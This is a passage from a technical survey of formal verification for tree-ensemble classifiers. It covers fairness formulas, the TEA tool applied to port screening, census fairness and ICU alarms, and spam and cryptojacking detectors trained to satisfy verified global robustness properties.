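Rule B by itself does not require a loss of this size. A model that does not use shaking satisfies the rule, however freely it uses the other three features. None of Kumar's 33 variants leaves shaking out. The EBM with a constraint on shaking could have learned a flat curve for it, so dropping the feature would probably not help EBMs much. XGBoost can combine the remaining features more freely, and its accuracy without shaking would show how much of the 13 points comes from the constraints on depth and distance. A model retrained on its own counterexamples, as researchers have done with spam detectors, would also be a useful comparison because that method does not require each tree to be monotone.

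## Fairness conditions written as readable formulas

A Christchurch model failed a rule even if it broke the rule only in a strip a few metres wide. Verdicts on fairness have the same weakness, because almost any model that uses a feature such as sex will treat some pair of otherwise identical people differently. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that looks for the conditions under which a model is fair and writes them as short logical formulas.

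### The fairness property

The property requires that changing only a sensitive feature never changes the decision. With sex as the sensitive feature, it reads:

for every x and x′ in D: if x and x′ differ only in sex, then f(x) = f(x′)

Calzavara and colleagues call this "lack of causal discrimination". Like monotonicity, it is a property of two inputs, but it constrains the class rather than the score. With several sensitive features, the class must stay the same for every combination of their values.

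The property is a form of individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people. Group fairness instead compares outcomes across groups, such as the shares of men and women who get a loan. Individual fairness does not depend on a test set or correct labels, so a program can check it for kinds of people who are rare in the data, which matters most for minorities.

The property rules out direct use of sex but not indirect discrimination, because "causal" refers only to the model's use of the feature. A lender could satisfy the property by deleting sex from the data and retraining. The new model might still refuse most women if it relied on something more common among women, such as part-time work.

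### Why "fails" tells an auditor little

Calzavara and colleagues cite an earlier solver-based method by Ignatiev and colleagues, which counts a model as fair only if sensitive features never affect its decisions. The method verified 2 of 40 models as fair. It gives the same verdict to a model that uses an applicant's sex in one rare situation and a model that uses it for half of all applicants.

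Testing tools such as Themis generate many inputs and can find more counterexamples, but they cannot prove that a particular group is safe from discrimination.

An auditor could get a more useful answer by narrowing the domain. In the paper's example, a model that fails a fairness check covering all applicants might still be fair to those with a monthly salary above $4,000. But the auditor would have to guess this condition before checking it. The new method finds such conditions automatically.

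### From boxes to formulas

A small random forest shows how this works. Three trees vote on each loan application, with income and debt in thousands, and two votes are enough for approval:

- tree 1 votes to approve if income is above 50
- tree 2 votes to approve if debt is at most 20
- tree 3 votes to approve if the applicant is a man

The first step, a stability analysis, examines the trees and returns a set of boxes, or ranges of feature values, that contain every input whose class could change with sex. Here it returns two boxes, one with income above 50 and debt above 20, and the other with income up to 50 and debt up to 20. Trees 1 and 2 disagree in both boxes, so tree 3 determines the class.

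Next, the program lists single conditions that put an applicant outside one of the boxes. For the first box, these are "income ≤ 50" and "debt ≤ 20", and for the second, "income > 50" and "debt > 20". Each of these four conditions overlaps the other box, so none is a finished formula, which must overlap neither. For instance, some applicants with an income above 50 also have a debt above 20, which puts them in the first box.

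The program then joins the conditions in pairs. Two of the six pairs are contradictory, such as "income ≤ 50 and income > 50", and two describe the boxes themselves. The other two overlap neither box and become formulas:

- income > 50 and debt ≤ 20
- income ≤ 50 and debt > 20

With a larger model, the program would keep adding conditions, one per round. It skips any longer formula that covers only people whom a shorter one already covers. Calzavara and colleagues give an example in which the first box is 1 < x₁ ≤ 5 and 3 < x₂ ≤ 8, and the second is 4 < x₁ ≤ 7 and 2 < x₂ ≤ 6. Each of four single conditions, such as x₁ ≤ 1, is enough on its own to exclude both boxes. Cutting the boxes out of the input space directly would also give the fair region, but with many features it could produce an exponential number of pieces. Because the program starts with single conditions, it finds the shortest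 formulas first.

### The interaction in a formula

The two loan formulas show that the effect of sex depends on income and debt. A man with an income of 60 and a debt of 30 gets the loan, but a woman with the same income and debt does not. If the debt is 10 instead, both get it.

This is an interaction in the decisions, but not necessarily in the score. If the score is the number of votes for approval, being a man adds one vote whatever the income and debt. That vote changes the decision only when the other two trees disagree. Suppose tree 3 instead approved every applicant with a debt of at most 20 and considered sex only for larger debts. The score would then contain an interaction too, and the formulas would be "income ≤ 50" and "debt ≤ 20". An auditor who sees only the formulas cannot tell which kind of model produced them.

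The formulas also leave out the decision. The original forest approves everyone who meets the first formula and refuses everyone who meets the second.

### What "sound and complete" means

Calzavara and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete. Soundness means that anyone who satisfies one of the formulas gets the same class for either sex. This remains true if the user stops the program early, because each formula has already passed the check against all the boxes.

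Completeness means that if the program runs to the end, its formulas cover everything outside the boxes. They cover every fair case only if the boxes are exact, and the stability analysis may return boxes that are too large. If it returned "income ≤ 50" with any debt as the second box in the loan example, the formula for low incomes and high debts would disappear, even though the forest refuses both men and women there. Stopping the program early can also leave fair cases without a formula. A person who satisfies no formula therefore gets the verdict "unknown" rather than "fails".

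### Results on three datasets

Calzavara and colleagues trained random forests of 5, 9 or 13 trees, each at most five or six questions deep. They used census data (Adult), data on loan applicants whom the model rates as good or bad risks (German credit), and patient data from a prediction contest (Health). Sex was the sensitive feature in all three. In addition to using the test sets, they generated 100,000 random inputs per dataset to cover more of the input space. They stopped the program after six rounds, which limits a formula to six conditions before the program merges similar ones.

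The largest forests gave these results:

| | Adult | German credit | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 45,222 | 1,000 | 166,842 |
| Test accuracy | 84.0% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Test cases outside every box | 99.4% | 62.5% | 98.0% |
| Test cases that satisfy a formula | 99.4% | 58.5% | 98.0% |
| Random inputs outside every box | 76.5% | 51.4% | 74.1% |
| Random inputs that satisfy a formula | 76.5% | 42.9% | 74.1% |
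| Running time | about 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 seconds |

Stopping early had little effect on coverage. Across all 18 forests, the formulas covered everything outside the boxes in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions all came from the German credit dataset, and a seventh round removed them.

Sex could affect the decision for at most 0.6% of people in the Adult test set and at most 23.5% of random inputs. Random inputs include combinations of features that no real person has, so 23.5% is not a share of any population. The higher limit still shows that the test result may not carry over to people who differ from those in the data.

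The test figures also put an upper limit on how much accuracy a simple repair could lose. If a developer entered every person into the Adult model as male, the model would satisfy the property everywhere. At most about 0.6% of its test decisions would change, so its accuracy could not fall by more than that. For German credit, the same argument gives a much weaker limit of 37.5%.

That limit corresponds to 75 of the 200 test applicants. It is unclear how many of them would actually get a different rating as the other sex. Running the model twice for each applicant, once as each sex, would show this, but Calzavara and colleagues do not report doing so. The model is also weak. It rates 146 of the 200 applicants correctly, while calling everyone a good risk would get 140 right.

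Short formulas covered most of the provable cases. Those with at most four conditions covered more than 90% in Adult, and those with at most two covered practically all in Health. German credit needed five conditions to reach about 80%. However, the number of formulas grew exponentially with each round for Adult and German credit, so an auditor could not read them all. Calzavara and colleagues therefore ranked them by repeatedly picking the formula that covered the most people in the training data and then removing those people.

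For Adult and Health, the top 10 formulas covered around 90% of the test set. For German credit, the paper gives 80% for the top 20. This must mean 80% of the provable cases, since all the formulas together cover only 58.5% of the test set. The top 20 therefore guarantee fairness for about half of the applicants. The top formulas also cover much less of the wider input space, with only around 30% of random inputs covered for Adult.

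Running time grows exponentially with the number of rounds and the complexity of the forest. Thirteen trees are also few compared with the 100 in the main XGBoost model for Christchurch, and it is unclear whether the method would be practical at that size.

### The German credit formulas

The highest-ranked formula for German credit has three conditions:

- the applicant has no checking account
- the savings entry is something other than "unknown/no savings account"
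- the applicant has no other installment plans

For anyone who meets all three conditions, changing the sex does not change the risk rating. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that the savings give the model enough information to decide without considering sex, but the formula does not prove this. A simpler possible explanation is that the forest rates nearly everyone without a checking account as a good risk, by such a margin that no single feature can reverse the result. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 88.3% of the people labelled as having no checking account are good customers. All five of the top formulas apply only to applicants without a checking account, so they guarantee nothing for applicants who have one.

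The data have a more serious problem. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the dataset, reports that the widely used version has severe coding errors. Sex appears only in a combined variable with marital status, in which single men and non-single women share a code, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. A "sex" feature derived from this variable mixes sex with marital status, and a proof about that feature does not show that the model treats men and women alike.

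Other parts of the formulas are also less clear than they look. Two of the five apply to credit amounts between 250 and 7,464.50 marks, but the amounts in the data were changed by an unknown transformation that preserves only their order. If "no checking account" is one of the wrong labels, all five formulas describe a different group of people from the one they name. These problems don't affect the proofs, which concern the trained model, but they do affect what an auditor can conclude from the proofs about real borrowers.

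### Whether experts understand the formulas

Calzavara and colleagues describe the formulas as "readily understandable by human experts", but they did not ask any experts. Their evidence is the length and number of the formulas, along with their own reading of three examples.

One of those readings shows that even a short formula can mislead. The second-ranked formula covers applicants with no checking account, a credit amount in the range above, and one of three credit histories. The paper takes this to mean that a good credit history is enough for the model to decide without considering sex. But one of the three histories is "delay in paying off in the past", which most lenders would not call good.

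Combining several formulas is harder still. Like the second formula, the fourth applies to people without a checking account and covers the same amounts, but it adds those with a critical credit history and no other installment plans. To see who is still left out, a reader must notice that one of the five possible histories, "all credits at this bank paid back duly", appears in neither the second nor the fourth. The fifth formula includes it, but only for people without a telephone. Formula length does not measure this difficulty, and only a test with readers could show whether auditors combine the formulas correctly.

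### Resilience

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) developed the stability analysis in *Beyond Robustness* for security problems in which an attacker alters a classifier's inputs to cause errors. The fairness method reuses it, treating sex as the only feature the attacker can alter.

The 2021 paper counts a test example as robust if the model classifies it correctly and no permitted alteration changes the class. This is stricter than local robustness, which does not require the class to be correct. Like the local pass rate, the share of robust examples depends on the test set. Suppose a model approves loans for incomes above 50, and applicants can misstate their income by up to 2. Among applicants who would repay the loan, one with an income of 53 is robust, but one with an income of 51.5 is not.

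To deal with this, Calzavara and colleagues define resilience. An example is resilient if it is robust and no permitted alteration changes the class of any input in a chosen neighbourhood around it. With a neighbourhood of 2 in either direction, the applicant with an income of 53 is not resilient, because a neighbour at 51.5 could be altered to 49.5, but an applicant with an income of 55 is resilient. In this one-feature case, a robustness check with a distance of 4 would give the same answer. But in the experiments, the attacker could alter only one feature while neighbours could differ in all of them, so increasing the attacker's range would not have been equivalent to checking resilience.

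Calzavara and colleagues tested how much robustness depends on the sample by making 100 variants of each test set, replacing every example with a random neighbour. For a forest of seven trees trained on breast cancer data, accuracy ranged from 94.1% to 95.6%, while robustness ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%.

Models can rank differently on resilience than on robustness. On the same data, an ordinary decision tree five questions deep had a robustness of 91.1% and an estimated resilience of 87.4%, while a tree trained to resist attacks had 94.1% and 79.3%. The second tree's robustness score had benefited more from a lucky test sample. The resilience estimates are lower bounds, but the worst cases among the 100 variants gave exactly the same figures, so the cautious analysis did not cause the reversal.

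The analysis is less exact for forests. It underestimated the robustness of ordinary forests with five to nine trees by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The boxes in the fairness experiments may be somewhat too large for the same reason, though those experiments used different datasets and permitted different changes. The analysis took seconds for nine trees and about 16 minutes for 17.

Resilience still depends on the original test set, because it covers only test sets whose examples are close to the original ones. A sample with a new type of applicant could give a very different result. The user also has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and a larger one lowers the measured resilience.

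### Uses of the boxes

Calzavara and colleagues also show how to make any classifier withhold its answer wherever the analysis cannot rule out a successful attack. A lender could do the same for fairness by sending to a human reviewer every application that satisfies none of the formulas. With the largest German credit forest, the reviewer would receive 41.5% of the test applications.

In 2022, Calzavara and colleagues proposed two further uses for their analysis. Testing tools could limit their search for discrimination to inputs that no formula covers, and a training algorithm could use the analysis to produce fairer forests. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), Zhao, Toda and Kitamura also divide the input space into boxes, but they search for pairs of boxes that contain violations and calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of unfair inputs. Their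 version of the fairness property permits small differences in the other features and can exclude low-confidence predictions.

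## Choosing models by specification in port screening, fairness and clinical tasks

Developers often train several models with nearly the same accuracy and must pick one. Gisolfi's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses specifications to help make this choice.

Gisolfi argues that a low error rate shows how often a model is wrong, but not what kinds of mistakes it makes. Experts also get hard cases wrong, so many errors are acceptable. The dangerous errors are those a person would easily avoid, such as failing to raise an alarm for a patient with extremely low blood oxygen.

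### Counting votes with true-or-false variables

Gisolfi's tool, the Tree Ensemble Accreditor (TEA), checks forests in which each tree casts one vote and the class with the most votes wins. Votes only need counting, so TEA can translate a whole forest into true-or-false variables and use a SAT solver. Kumar used an SMT solver because Kumar's XGBoost models add up decimal numbers.

Each question in a tree, such as "is income at most 50?", becomes one variable. Other variables record which nodes an input reaches and which class each tree votes for. With only these variables, the solver could send the same applicant down a branch for incomes up to 10 in one tree and a branch for incomes above 20 in another. TEA therefore adds constraints on the order of the thresholds, such as that an income of at most 10 is also at most 20.

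The main step is counting the votes. Let S(j, m) mean that at least j of the first m trees vote for a class. Then:

S(j, m) is true exactly when S(j, m − 1) is true, or when S(j − 1, m − 1) is true and tree m votes for the class

In the three-tree loan forest from the fairness example, trees 1 and 3 vote to approve a loan for a man with an income of 60 and a debt of 30. Tree 1's vote makes S(1, 2) true. Tree 3's vote then makes S(2, 3) true, so the forest approves the loan.

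The result, called a certificate, is either a proof that no counterexample exists or a counterexample. The variables record only which side of each threshold a value is on, so a counterexample gives a range for each feature rather than a single point. In one demonstration, Gisolfi tried to prove that a forest of six trees never ends in a tie. The solver found that the trees tie 3–3 on every input with x₁ between 0.057 and 0.201 and x₂ between −2.100 and −1.502.

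TEA is not always faster than other tools. On simulated vehicle collisions, TEA took 1,950 seconds for 3,000 local robustness checks on a forest of 25 deep trees, while an earlier tool, VoTE, took 2,520 seconds. With 20 trees of the same depth, TEA took 965 seconds and VoTE took 367. VoTE's times come from its developers' paper, so the machines and the exact forests differ.

Gisolfi also compared types of model on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. TEA settled each of eight safety properties for a decision tree in less than five minutes. Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, reached its 12-hour limit on two of them. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference came from the solver and how much from the tree being simpler, but a developer who needs proofs may reasonably choose a tree because it is simpler.

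### Six models for screening vehicles

At US ports of entry, sensors scan passing vehicles for radiation, and officers inspect the suspicious ones. Harmless natural materials also trigger the sensors, so a classifier could prevent many unnecessary inspections, as long as it never clears a dangerous load. Gisolfi examined six forests, M0 to M5, with accuracies between 98.60% and 98.69% on a test set of over 100,000 samples with more than 300 features.

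The physicists on the project wanted to know whether the choice of vehicle could hide a radiation source. For each test sample, TEA let about ten vehicle features vary by up to three standard deviations, held the others fixed and searched for a change of class. M1, M3 and M5, which share one set of training conditions, passed for every sample. M0, M2 and M4 failed for between 2 and 44 samples per 100,000. M0 is the most accurate of the six, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked a model that fails this check.

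In one counterexample, the model clears a dangerous source if the values for the vehicle's size and payload are both low. The size value must lie between 0 and 5.6, although the check let it vary by 432 in either direction. Random tests would rarely hit such a narrow range, and they would also need the right payload.

The three passing models were checked only locally, for the sources in the test set and for changes of up to three standard deviations. This does not fully support Gisolfi's claim that the models will never lower a vehicle's assessed risk because of vehicle features alone. A smuggler with a different source might still find a vehicle that hides it.

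Gisolfi then used robustness differently from most researchers, who want as many robust predictions as possible. Gisolfi argues that a model should be robust only where it is correct, because a wrong prediction that stays the same under large changes to the input is a confident error. A correct but fragile prediction may be right only by luck, as a result of measurement noise.

To compare the models, TEA searched for the largest change to all features at once that leaves the predicted class the same. It did this for 1,000 sampled predictions of each kind: correct alarms, correct clearances, false alarms and missed threats. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same when every feature could vary by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. The alarm threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 0.25%.

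| Model | Passes vehicle check | Correct alarms | Correct clearances | False alarms | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | no | 54.2% | 52.0% | 3.6% | 11.0% |
| M1 | yes | 1.4% | 74.6% | 1.6% | 24.4% |
| M2 | no | 74.6% | 60.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| M3 | yes | 3.6% | 76.6% | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| M4 | no | 4.4% | 48.6% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| M5 | yes | 46.6% | 68.2% | 8.2% | 25.4% |

Gisolfi looks for models that are robust on more than 50% of true positives and of true negatives, and on less than 25% of wrong predictions. Only M0 and M2 meet these limits, and both fail the vehicle check. M5 looks like the best compromise, since it passes the vehicle check and misses only two of the limits, both narrowly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it misses only one, by 0.2 percentage points. It has the lowest accuracy of the six models, but only by about 0.1 points.

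The ranking depends on the chosen distance. At a quarter of the interquartile range, between 71% and 78% of missed threats are robust in each of the six models, so none comes close to the ideal. The unit also matters, because extreme values in the data inflate the standard deviation but hardly affect the interquartile range. When Gisolfi measured changes in standard deviations, the share of robust samples in one model fell from 95.5% at 0.0022 standard deviations to 6.1% at 0.1.

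"Robust only where correct" also differs from the vehicle rule because checking it requires correct labels. It is therefore a statistic about a test set and guarantees nothing about a new vehicle.

### Listing every unfair region

For fairness, Gisolfi checked a global two-input property, which requires that changing only a protected feature, such as sex, not shift the vote by more than a given share of the trees. Calzavara and colleagues required only that the class stay the same. Under Gisolfi's property, a shift from 10–0 to 6–4 can count as unfair even though the class stays the same, which makes sense if people read the vote as a measure of risk or confidence.

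The test used ten forests that predict from the Adult census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each had ten trees, and they differed only in their random training seed. Accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 83.8%. The most votes that changing a person's sex could shift ranged from three to six across the forests. For marital status, the maximum ranged from six to all ten.

Gisolfi notes that the most accurate models are often not the fairest. In the most accurate forest, changing marital status could reverse all ten votes. The second most accurate forest had the smallest shift for sex and tied for the smallest for race, at three votes each. But changing marital status could reverse every vote there too, so the choice of forest depends on which features the developer wants to protect.

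A failed check produces only one counterexample. To find the others, TEA forbids the combination of leaves that produced it, runs the solver again and repeats this until no solution remains. Gisolfi did this for one forest with race and sex as the protected features, counting every region in which the vote shifted by at least six trees. These are the results for four of the ten groups:

| Group with fewer votes for a high income | Compared with Black men | Compared with Black women | Compared with white men | Compared with white women |
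|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | – | 37 | 0 | 106 |
| Black women | 829 | – | 8,582 | 62 |
| White men | 0 | 49 | – | 25 |
| White women | 1,337 | 0 | 1,386 | – |

In 8,582 regions, a Black woman gets at least six fewer votes than an otherwise identical white man, and the reverse happens in 49 regions. Race alone never makes a six-vote difference between Black and white men, but in 62 regions it puts Black women at least six votes behind white women. A single counterexample could not reveal this interaction between race and sex.

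However, these are counts of regions, not people. A region may be tiny or contain nobody, and a forest that splits the input space more finely can produce more regions without being less fair. Gisolfi also tested a warning system that compares each new prediction with the list of unfair regions. Depending on the forest, it flagged between 1 and 303 of 40,700 test cases, always less than 1%.

The group most often at a disadvantage can also change with the minimum vote shift counted. With marital status and sex as the protected attributes, Gisolfi found that this group was married women with an absent spouse for shifts of at least six votes, and divorced men for shifts of at least eight.

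### Impossible inputs and rare ones

Some of these regions contain only people who cannot exist. A solver has no built-in rules about marriage, so it may return a husband who has never married. There is a good case for ignoring such inputs, because they harm nobody. Yet a single one is enough to make the model fail the specification, and retraining the model to remove it may reduce accuracy on real people. Gisolfi adds that proofs about implausible regions are correct but can dilute the findings about plausible ones.

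There are also practical reasons to keep rare inputs. A test set already shows how a model handles common cases, so a proof adds most where data are scarce. At a port, a smuggler can choose an unusual vehicle. Inputs missing from the data can also still occur. The pneumonia data, for example, contained no normal heart rates.

One solution is to write rules that exclude only impossible cases, as Béjar and colleagues did with constraints on patients. Gisolfi suggests rules such as that a married person must have reached the minimum age for marriage and that someone who has never worked cannot be an executive. But nobody could list all such rules.

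TEA therefore offers an automatic alternative. It draws a box around each training example and searches only inside the boxes. With a as a training example and ζ as the permitted distance for each feature, an input x is plausible if:

for at least one a: |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ζᵢ for every feature i

For a two-input property, both inputs must lie in a box. Translating "at least one box" directly could make the formula grow exponentially. TEA avoids this with the standard Tseitin transformation, which adds variables so that the formula grows only in proportion to the number of boxes.

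In a small experiment, this restriction made the unfair regions more balanced between groups. One type of unfairness had apparently dominated the full list because it was common far from any data. Gisolfi leaves open whether the remaining counterexamples are more useful to developers.

The boxes measure only distance, so they cannot distinguish impossible cases from rare ones. For example, a seventeen-year-old widow may lie outside every box. A large ζ would include her, but it would also include more impossible cases.

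### Moving the alarm threshold in intensive care

The clinical application shows the possible drawbacks of this choice. When a bedside monitor sounds, a nurse may be able to deal with the problem or may need a physician. Gisolfi used vital signs from step-down and intensive care units at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. A doctor and a nurse each rated the severity of the same events, and Gisolfi trained a ten-tree forest on each set of labels, with 837 samples for each forest.

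The specification has six simple rules for when the model must report a severe event. Because the rules are readable, it is easy to spot a mistake in one of the thesis's tables, which gives the third rule as a heart rate of at most 130 instead of the "above 130" used in the results. The table's version would require an alert for almost every patient.

Each leaf votes for "severe" if the share of severe training cases in it reaches a threshold T. Lowering T can only add such votes, so each rule has a highest value of T at which it holds. Gisolfi tried 50 thresholds and checked the rules only within boxes around the training patients, extending 0.08 or 0.25 standard deviations in each direction. The highest thresholds that satisfied each rule were:

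| Condition for a severe-event alert | Doctor's labels, 0.08 | Doctor's labels, 0.25 | Nurse's labels, 0.08 | Nurse's labels, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen ≤ 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Heart rate ≤ 20 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Heart rate > 130 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Breathing rate > 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Blood oxygen ≤ 85% and breathing rate > 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
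| Diastolic pressure > 100 and systolic pressure > 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gisolfi marks these thresholds on a curve that plots detected severe events against false alarms, so a hospital can see how many false alarms each rule would bring. Both models satisfy the blood-pressure rule only at T = 0, where every leaf votes for an alert and the false-alarm rate is 100%. Neither model can meet all six rules through threshold tuning and still be of any use, although the thesis abstract presents tuning as a simple way to meet a safety requirement.

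Without the blood-pressure rule, the model with the nurse's labels satisfies the other five rules at a threshold of 0.27. With the larger boxes, the threshold drops to 0.14, so the model raises more alerts, but the guarantee extends to less typical patients. The model with the doctor's labels also fails the first rule at every useful threshold. The model with the nurse's labels therefore meets the specification better, although one nurse and one doctor are little evidence about their professions.

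Even the larger boxes may not cover the patients who matter most. If no training patient has a heart rate close to 20, no box reaches that range, and the second rule holds without testing the model. This might explain the rule's high thresholds.

A hospital could instead keep the original threshold and add the six rules after the model, so that the system raises an alert whenever one of their conditions applies. For rules this simple, that seems better than tuning. It would guarantee all six rules for every patient and add false alarms only among patients who meet a condition, whereas a lower threshold also adds them among other patients. Gisolfi, however, sees it as an advantage that tuning makes the extra component unnecessary.

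### Rules taken from the data

The clinical rules came from medical knowledge. Gisolfi also presents early work on finding candidate rules automatically. An algorithm takes two features at a time and searches for rectangles in which nearly all training examples have the same class. Each rectangle is a candidate rule, and TEA checks whether the model predicts that class everywhere inside it.

This leads to a strict definition of a correct interpretation as a rule that the model never violates. Many explanation methods fit a simple model to a complex one and leave people to judge whether the explanation is accurate. Gisolfi argues that a machine should be able to verify its accuracy.

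In the loan model from the first section, suppose nearly everyone with an income between 40 and 60 and a debt between 20 and 30 repaid. The algorithm might propose the rule "approve applicants in this range". The solver would reject this rule because the model denies loans to those with an income of 50 or more. With that exception added, the rule would be a correct interpretation of the model, and the exception would show the model's fault.

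A mined rule can still be wrong about the world, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia records, and a model that learned the same pattern would pass the check. So someone who knows the subject has to read each mined rule before it becomes a requirement.

### Silas and later tools

Three years before the thesis, *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool that trains forests and audits them against the user's specifications. A specification has two formulas, one that must be true of every input the model labels positive and one that must be true of every input it labels negative. The formulas can include arithmetic, so a user can compare two features directly, whereas TEA's clinical rules can only set ranges for individual features. But a Silas specification describes one input at a time, so it cannot express monotonicity or TEA's fairness property.

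Silas checks each tree separately with an SMT solver. If every tree satisfies the specification, so does the forest, because at least one tree must support the winning class. Bride and colleagues chose this method because checking every combination of leaves becomes impractical for large forests, and separate checks can run in parallel.

Like Kumar's shortcut for rule B, this method may fail to prove a property that holds. For example, the three-tree loan forest satisfies the requirement that every approved applicant has an income above 50 or a debt of at most 20, because trees 1 and 2 outvote tree 3 whenever both conditions are false. But tree 3 votes to approve every man, so it violates the requirement on its own and Silas cannot certify the forest. TEA can certify it because it counts the trees' votes. Unlike TEA, Silas also has a training mode that produces models guaranteed to satisfy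 a specification.

In 2021, Wang, Hou and colleagues, including one of Silas's developers, took the opposite approach. *Tree Ensemble Property Verification from A Testing Perspective* describes a tool that can prove violations but not their absence. The tool first builds a simpler set of rules that imitates the forest and finds the region where those rules break the property. A generative network trained on the original data then produces realistic examples from that region, and the tool runs the forest on them. This makes it practical to test forests of 100 trees with unlimited depth.

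Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with a doctor's rule for diagnosing diabetes, although the rule's limits, such as 7.51 pregnancies, do not look like ones a doctor would write. The counterexample, a 21-year-old woman with eight pregnancies, is possible but extremely unusual, which shows that a generator trained on real data can still return such cases.

More recent work covers some of what TEA leaves out. Kumar's method handles boosted trees, and Zhao, Toda and Kitamura bound how much of the input space is unfair, which a count of regions does not measure.

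## Spam and cryptojacking detectors trained to satisfy global properties

A classifier that recognises spam accounts by the links they post may be accurate on past data but fail once spammers post fewer links to avoid detection. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) specify which easy changes must not help an attacker, and train classifiers until a solver proves that they meet the specification. Their method turns every counterexample into a correction automatically, whereas Kumar left an engineer to choose the correction after each failed check.

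Chen and colleagues used three datasets. A low-cost feature is one that an attacker can change without much time, effort or money.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Low-cost features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking websites | 4,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Twitter spam accounts | 40,000 | 15 | 8 |
| Spam links on Twitter | 422,672 | 25 | 4 |

Cryptojacking websites secretly use their visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

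### Local pass rates and attackers

Suppose a spam detector passes a local robustness check for 99.9% of 4,000 test accounts. If future accounts resemble the test set, about one in a thousand will fail the check. But a spammer can search for a profile that fails, either like the four that failed in testing or of a new kind, and register thousands of accounts with it.

Chen and colleagues add that the data often change in security applications such as malware detection. A pass rate measured on last year's examples may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. The resilience measure of Calzavara and colleagues also covers inputs near the test examples, but an attacker is not limited to those inputs.

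A global property holds for every input, so it applies whichever input an attacker starts from. However, it covers only the kinds of change described in the specification.

### The five properties

The classifiers label an input malicious if its score s is at least 0. They also convert the score into a probability p. With the common logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a score of 0 corresponds to 50% and a score of 3.89 to 98%. All five properties compare two inputs, x and x′:

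- Monotonicity: for every x and x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then s(x) ≤ s(x′). An example is the number of accounts a user follows, because spammers follow many people in the hope that some will follow them back. The direction can also be reversed, as for the number of followers, which are expensive to buy.
- Stability: for every x and x′: if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ c. An example is the number of tweets, which a spammer can easily change to any value.
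- High confidence: for every x and x′: if x and x′ differ only in low-cost features and p(x) ≥ 0.98, then s(x′) ≥ 0. An example is whether a website uses a hash function from a list of those common in mining, because an attacker can hide the function behind another name. On the Twitter data, the attacker may change only one low-cost feature at a time.
- Redundancy: to escape a detection with at least 98% confidence, an attacker must change features in at least two groups. The total number of tweets and the daily number form one such group, and the lengths of the user name and the profile description form another.
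- Small neighbourhood: if every feature changes by at most ε standard deviations, the score changes by at most c × ε. For spam accounts, a change of up to 0.1 standard deviations in features such as account age may move the score by at most 5.

The small-neighbourhood property limits the score rather than the class, so it can hold even where the class changes.

Chen and colleagues based some of these choices on prices. They analysed 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with user names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. The specification therefore treats name length as a low-cost feature only from five characters upwards, and requires that a longer name never make an account look less suspicious. For spam links, the directions came partly from the data, in which spam links tended to belong to larger networks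 of redirecting servers, plausibly because spammers reuse servers.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The models are lists of rules, each with a condition and a number, and the score is the sum of the numbers from all rules whose conditions are met. In the paper's small cryptojacking example, one rule adds −1.99 to the score if a website does not use WebAssembly (a technology for running fast code in a browser) and has at most one web worker (a background process). Every tree ensemble can be written this way, with one rule per leaf, but the rules do not have to form trees.

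The example requires that more web workers never make a website look less suspicious. One round of training has four steps:

1. The verifier looks for a violation and finds two websites that both use WebAssembly. The one with three web workers has a lower score than the one with a single worker.
2. The program identifies the rules that produce the two scores. Here a single rule determines each score, with the number R₁ for one worker and R₂ for three.
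3. It adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ and retrains the model for one pass through the data, adjusting the numbers to satisfy the constraint.
4. The verifier checks the new model. In this example, the property now holds and training stops.

For example, if R₁ were 1.2 and R₂ were 0.8, the smallest adjustment that satisfies the constraint would set both to 1.0. The adjustment corrects every pair of websites that meets the same two conditions, not just the pair the verifier found.

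Retraining can also move the thresholds in the conditions. To allow this, the program temporarily replaces each sharp threshold with a steep curve, so that small changes in a threshold change the error gradually. Moving the thresholds can create new violations, so the guarantee comes from the final check rather than from the constraints.

One round of retraining is often not enough. In another example, the property requires that changing the share of a user's tweets that contain links changes the score by at most 1. The verifier finds an account with 2,000 followers whose score changes by 1.31 when this share falls from 0.9 to 0.223. The model still violates the property after one round of retraining.

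The full method starts with one tree, repairs it, adds another tree and repairs the whole model again. The verifier expresses the search for a violation as an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities whose variables here are all 0 or 1. Each threshold question and each rule gets two variables, one for x and one for x′.

Chen and colleagues warn that the method may fail to find a model. For these five properties, however, the constraints can never contradict each other, because a model whose rules all return 0 satisfies all of them. The practical risk is that the detector performs poorly or the search takes too long.

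### Detection rates

The table shows results for 4,000 test accounts. "Spam found" is the true positive rate, and "false alarms" is the share of legitimate accounts that the model flags.

| Model | Spam found | False alarms | Global properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | none |
| XGBoost with monotone constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% | monotonicity |
| Rules trained for monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% | monotonicity |
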